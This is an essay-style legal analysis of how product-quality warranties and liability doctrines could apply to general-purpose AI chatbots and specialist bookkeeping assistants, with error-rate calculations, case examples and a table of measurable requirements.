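According to legalguide.ie's *Common Law Position and Reform*, English courts once held that goods with several common purposes needed to be reasonably fit for only one of them. UK legislation reversed that rule, and Irish courts have not followed the old rule either. Under it, a chatbot that wrote good letters would have passed even if it handled invoices badly. The current British wording covers "all the purposes", so doing one common job badly could in theory make the whole product unsatisfactory.

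An error rate averaged across jobs does not predict the rate a particular customer will see, because every customer uses the model for a different mix of jobs. A single rate cannot describe results for shops with different shares of handwritten invoices, and it would be even less informative for a chatbot that got 1% of summaries and 15% of tax questions wrong.

*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2025) attributes the difficulty of testing general-purpose models to how they are trained. Developers train a narrow system for one task, so a tester knows what to measure and which inputs to include, and another tester can repeat the result. They train a general-purpose model to predict text, so testers measure broad abilities such as reasoning, which often poorly predict how well the model will do a particular job. The *International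 AI Safety Report* (2025) adds that the many possible uses make reliability problems hard to predict, and that tests before release miss problems that appear only in real use.

Courts have some experience with products that a supplier sells unchanged to everyone. In *Hamilton v Papakura District Council and Watercare Services Ltd* (2002), a New Zealand case, growers claimed that herbicides in the town water had damaged their unusually sensitive crops. They lost because the supplier had met the accepted standards for water and the growers had not shown that they had told it about their special needs.

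An AI company could argue that a chatbot is like town water, and that customers with demanding uses must say so before they buy. Chatbot customers do describe their purpose when they type a request, but only after they have subscribed. The comparison is weaker on standards, because the water supplier had an accepted standard to meet and chatbot companies do not.

### Leaving it to the courts

A judge can decide one dispute without listing every purpose a general-purpose model might serve. Lim (2022), in *B2B Artificial Intelligence Transactions*, argues that satisfactory quality for an AI system can be defined only under a specific contract, not in the abstract. For American sales law, *An Inevitable Truism* (2026) similarly argues that the UCC could cover self-driving cars with minor changes.

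Rane explains why the law often prefers flexible standards to fixed rules. A speed limit of 25 miles an hour is easy to apply but doesn't vary with the circumstances, while a ban on driving too fast for the weather does. She also points out that few disputes reach court, which suggests to her that people mostly agree about what is reasonable.

That inference is doubtful for AI products, because customers also stay out of court when a claim would cost more than the subscription. With so few cases, judges can hardly develop a standard. A ruling that one version of a chatbot handled invoices badly would also be little guide to how the next version performs, or to the quality of the chatbot's legal advice.

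Courts may not need a precise standard for the worst products. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar et al., 2022) reviews 283 reported AI failures and describes many systems that lacked basic functionality. ScaleFactor, for example, claimed to have AI that could replace small businesses' accountants. Former employees said human accountants did most of the work, and some customers said they received books full of errors. Raji and colleagues conclude that "defunct" AI breaches both American implied warranties. This is convincing for a product that does not do its job, but it does not settle whether a chatbot that files 95% of invoices correctly also breaches them.

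### Advertised purposes and actual uses

Wang and colleagues recommend regulating the uses of AI and their consequences instead of the underlying model. Courts could apply the same idea to the quality standards by treating a chatbot's ordinary purposes as those that its seller advertises and most of its customers have. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI asks a judge to toss an amended ChatGPT privacy suit* (2026) describes a lawsuit that quotes OpenAI's reports. In one, OpenAI called ChatGPT a "healthcare ally" that 40 million people consult each day, and in another it reported that 200 million people a month ask ChatGPT financial questions. Those figures would be good evidence that answering health and financial questions is an ordinary purpose of ChatGPT.

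OpenAI describes the product differently when it is sued, as in the case covered by CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026). According to scenarica's *The Warning Label*, the company replied that it never designed ChatGPT to replace a healthcare provider, and that its terms warn users against relying on it as their only source of medical guidance.

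A product can be widely used for something it is not suited to. Many people stand on chairs to change light bulbs, but a chair that tips over when they do is not necessarily a bad chair. Demand also does not make a task possible, and Raji and colleagues describe some that no AI could ever do, such as detecting criminality from a person's face.

A seller that promotes a use, or reports it proudly, has little excuse for calling it misuse later. Raji and colleagues give the example of Amazon's face recognition service. When the American Civil Liberties Union tested the service at its default setting, it falsely matched 28 members of Congress with police mugshots. Amazon answered that police should set the confidence threshold at 95% or 99%. But its promotional material had used 80% or 85%, and the advice to raise the threshold was deep in manuals that customers did not read. To determine the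 product's real purpose, a court would do better to start with the default settings and the promotion than with the terms of service.

This approach gives companies a reason to stop publishing usage figures. A court could order them to disclose their usage logs, but only after somebody had sued.

### A separate standard for each use

Standards bodies could instead set a separate error limit for each of the most common uses. EU courts already have to consider technical standards when they judge digital products, and courts elsewhere could treat them as evidence of what buyers may expect.

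General AI standards do not go this far. According to *The SMART+ Framework for AI Systems* (2025), ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, treats reliability as proof that a system is fit for its intended use. Under the framework, developers set their own targets for accuracy and reproducibility. *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?* (2026) warns that a stated purpose can be misleading if it conflicts with what specialists know. Bookkeepers would therefore need to work with engineers to write a standard for filing invoices.

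Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, has proposed that a manufacturer of self-driving cars should satisfy its duty to design the driving software safely if tests before sale show that its fleet is at least twice as safe as conventional vehicles. He argues that the fleet's record is a better measure of the design than the circumstances of one crash, because the same operating system drives every car. The manufacturer would also have to warn buyers about the remaining risk, which it could do by disclosing the cost of insuring the car.

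The proposal transfers well to a bookkeeping assistant, which also uses one model for every customer. However, it would lack a comparator, because nobody keeps records for bookkeepers equivalent to the crash rates recorded for conventional cars. A chatbot would need a separate comparator for each use. A broader proposal published in Lawfare would combine FDA-style review of AI's safety and effectiveness before sale with product liability lawsuits afterwards. Reviewing effectiveness, though, also requires specifying what the product is supposed to do.

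Sellers can also avoid a standard too closely tied to a technology. Wang and colleagues describe how EU rules on genetically modified crops covered one laboratory technique, so seed producers switched to causing random mutations with chemicals and radiation, which may be just as risky. A standard for "AI bookkeeping assistants" might similarly lead sellers to rename their products. One for "software that files invoices" would be harder to escape, because it would cover specialist assistants, chatbots used for the job and ordinary programs.

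### Price, disclosure and contract

Large customers can negotiate their own standard. In a tax system Lim describes, the accounting firm Deloitte supplies the tax rules and training material, the customer supplies its payroll and ledger data, and both correct the labels. They can specify in their contract who is responsible for which errors, what the system costs and how much the customer can recover.

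Lim thinks English courts should be more willing to uphold a cap on damages that the supplier can justify with evidence, or a refusal to pay for errors in the customer's own data, than a clause excluding all liability, because the first two are more likely to be reasonable. Lim also thinks a warning that machine learning is a "black box" should not excuse poor quality, because the customer does not learn from it what is wrong with the product.

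A shopkeeper who subscribes online cannot negotiate like this. The price of a chatbot does not help her much either, because it covers every use. An insurance premium, as in Geistfeld's proposal for cars, would be more informative because it combines the frequency of errors with their cost. The basic premium of about £35 a month for an assistant with a 2% misfiling rate would fall to about £3.50 for one with a 0.2% rate, and she could compare those figures without understanding a confidence interval. But an insurer would need to know what she would use the chatbot for before it could quote a premium.

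A proposed American law may make published claims easier to enforce. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* explains that the AI LEAD Act would classify AI systems as products and allow lawsuits for breach of express warranty when those systems cause harm. This would help buyers whose seller had stated an error rate, but it would give other sellers another reason not to state one.

### Judging the maker or the damage

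Some legal scholars think software should not be judged by whether it fails. Choi (2019) argues in *Crashworthy Code* that failures in complex software are statistically inevitable, so demanding perfect code would delay useful products without improving them. He borrows a doctrine from the late 1960s, when American courts began holding carmakers responsible for designs that injured people during a crash, whatever had caused the crash. Software makers would similarly have a duty to make failures less harmful.

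Choi has also argued for a negligence approach to AI because it directs attention to the people who design, test and maintain the system, as quoted in Slashdot's *Can AI Developers Be Held Liable for Negligence?* Ramakrishnan offers a qualified defence of applying negligence law to developers of foundation models, the general models on which other companies build products. One practical argument for this approach is that a claimant may struggle to prove a design defect because, as the National Law Review notes, no specific piece of programming produces a given answer.

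A developer's conduct is also easier to judge than a general-purpose model's output. Whatever customers use the model for, a court can check whether the developer tested it, monitored it and responded to complaints.

Raji and colleagues argue that many products fail at their basic job, and that a court should have no difficulty finding those defective. They accept that nobody can build a model that handles every unusual case, or prove that complex software has no bugs. Choi and Ramakrishnan are also mainly concerned with injury, which negligence suits better than it suits a shopkeeper's complaint about value for money.

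Choi's point about damage is still useful in a quality claim. If an assistant shows each invoice beside its entry and lets the shopkeeper undo a mistake with one click, correcting an error might cost her £2 instead of £10. A 2% error rate would then cost her about £83 a year instead of £416, and a reasonable buyer might well accept it.

### The bookkeeping assistant in court

Suppose a shopkeeper pays £20 a month for an AI assistant that misfiles 2% of invoices and comes with no accuracy figure. The assistant's purpose is obvious, so she would not have to prove that she told the seller what that purpose was.

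How the law classifies the software is a bigger problem. Lim argues that English courts are likely to treat AI software sold to a business as a service, in which case a shopkeeper who bought it must prove that the seller lacked reasonable care and skill. He draws an analogy with a popcorn factory that burned down because of a badly designed fire suppression system. The supplier had been careless, but the court held the factory's owner responsible for 75% of the loss because the factory had no sprinklers and the popcorn area was not separated from the rest of the building. A shopkeeper who never checked her accounts could lose part of her compensation in the same way.

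If an Australian court treated the assistant as goods, it would consider whether a buyer who knew the error rate would have found the product acceptable. As a rough estimate, filing 2,080 invoices a year by hand, at 50p each, would cost the buyer £1,040. The subscription costs £240, leaving £800 to cover errors. At £10 an error, the assistant saves her money only if it misfiles fewer than 80 invoices, or about 3.8%. If she would misfile 1% herself, the break-even rate rises to about 4.8%.

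At 2%, the assistant is worth having on these figures, and her claim would probably fail unless similarly priced rivals did much better. At 5%, she would be better off without the assistant and would have a strong claim. Between those rates, the result would depend on how well the rivals performed. The break-even point is only an upper limit on the acceptable rate, because a product can save its buyer a little money and still be far worse than everything else on the market.

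An American court might be less generous to her. It would first have to apply the UCC to an online subscription. If it then followed the Siri ruling, it would require only basic fitness, and even a 5% error rate might meet that standard. Raji and colleagues note that if she did win, warranty damages would be limited roughly to the value of the sale.

### The same job given to a chatbot

Now suppose she gives the invoices to a general chatbot, which misfiles 5% of them. Her records are just as good and her losses are the same, but her legal position is much weaker.

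She would have to show that people commonly buy chatbots to file invoices. The 200 million people who ask ChatGPT about money each month would be weak evidence, because explaining a pension is a different job from filing a year's invoices. A claim of fitness for a particular purpose would also be hard to prove if she subscribed without telling the company she wanted to file invoices. The company would want to compare its product with other chatbots instead of bookkeeping software, and if those chatbots also misfiled 5% of invoices, its error rate would look normal. The company could also point out that she wrote the instructions herself.

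Daily Journal's *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance* (2026) describes a current lawsuit by the owner of a bridal design business, who bought a premium subscription for help with strategy and documents. She alleges that ChatGPT produced inadequate confidentiality agreements, which she sent to manufacturers. She says she asked the chatbot to sign a contract promising to tell the truth, and that it supplied what it called a binding electronic signature.

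Her claims, as Daily Journal reports them, are for misrepresentation, breach of contract and violations of state consumer laws, not breach of an implied warranty. Law professor Robin Feldman told the newspaper that courts will have to consider whether such a product is defective or the customer used it improperly, and whether a general warning about mistakes is enough. A misrepresentation claim avoids the problem of ordinary purposes because the plaintiff can rely on what OpenAI said ChatGPT could do.

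It is also unclear whether every chatbot is a product. McWaters and Stubblefield (2026) describe *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a court treated a chatbot as a product because the complaint concerned its design. A complaint about wrong invoice entries concerns a chatbot's output, so another court could find that *Garcia* does not apply. Customers who pay nothing may have even less protection. *AI and Consumer Rights in India* (Kumar, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) notes that India's consumer law excludes free services.

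A 5% error rate could therefore be unacceptable in a specialist assistant but acceptable in a chatbot built on the same model, because the specialist seller chose the task, charged for it and had the chance to test it. This difference should shrink if the chatbot company advertises bookkeeping or adds a button for it. Some failures, such as inventing an invoice the customer never uploaded, would count against a chatbot whatever its purpose.

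The specialist seller might want to recover its losses from the model's developer. Wang and colleagues explain that, in American product liability law, the supplier of a component is usually liable only if the component was itself defective or the supplier was substantially involved in integrating it. This rule is hard to apply to a model that the seller has trained further, because nobody can cleanly separate the developer's work from the seller's. A developer that never promised anything about invoices would have a good defence.

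### What a measurable requirement would specify

A general-purpose model can be held to a measurable standard for one use at a time. A requirement for filing invoices would need at least six parts, and a seller could exploit each.

| Part | Example | An easy way to game it |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Filing typed, photographed and handwritten invoices in English | Return every difficult invoice to the customer |
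| Usage mix | A random sample of what customers sent last quarter | Test mostly typed invoices |
| Unit of failure | An invoice with a wrong date, amount, tax or account | Count only "critical" errors |
| Comparator | Similarly priced rivals and a competent bookkeeper | Choose weak rivals or a beginner |
| Bound | Below 2% with 95% confidence | Repeat the test and report the best result |
| Version | Every version, before customers get it | Switch to a cheaper model after the test |

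The choice of comparator can overturn a result. Raji and colleagues describe Microsoft's 2018 claim that its Chinese-to-English translation was as accurate as a human's. Outside researchers found that the claim did not hold when they judged whole documents or compared the system with expert translators.

The confidence bound makes the seller's test stricter than the 2% limit alone. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate was below 2%, the seller's assistant could make at most 29 errors in a sample of 2,000 invoices. An assistant with a true rate of 1.5% would pass slightly less than half the time, and one with a true rate of 1% would pass about 98% of the time. A seller who wanted to pass reliably would therefore need an error rate of about 1%. If the buyer instead had to show with the same confidence that the rate was above 2%, she would need to find more than about 50 errors. An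 assistant with a true rate of 2% would make about 40 errors, so whichever side had to prove its case would usually fail.

Testing a chatbot this way would be expensive. Testing ten common uses would mean grading 20,000 answers for each version, which would take about 1,700 hours at five minutes an answer. A large AI company could afford that, but a small one might not. Setting reliability requirements only for the most common or most harmful uses would be more realistic, and the general quality standards would cover the rest.

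A strict limit could also lead sellers to remove features that people find useful. If an assistant misfiles 1% of typed invoices and 11% of handwritten ones, for an overall error rate of 2%, its seller could cut that rate to 1% by making it refuse handwriting. A shop with four handwritten invoices a week would then have to file those itself, even though the assistant had been getting nearly nine in ten right.

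Strict liability could also discourage safeguards. Geistfeld (2026), in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, describes a "perfection tax" on safety features with goals such as "do not crash". If the law defines a malfunction as any departure from what the maker intended, every failure of such a feature is a malfunction, however good the feature is. Geistfeld would instead ask whether the feature performed more dangerously than adequately warned consumers would expect. The same problem could affect a shopkeeper's bookkeeping assistant that flags doubtful invoices. If the seller had to pay whenever the assistant missed an error, the seller might remove the flags, and the shopkeeper would have to find all the errors herself.

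A refund tied to a stated error rate would discourage sellers less than a ban. The seller could keep the handwriting feature, disclose that it gets about one receipt in nine wrong, and pay refunds only if regular checks showed a higher error rate. Shops that found the rate too high could turn the feature off.
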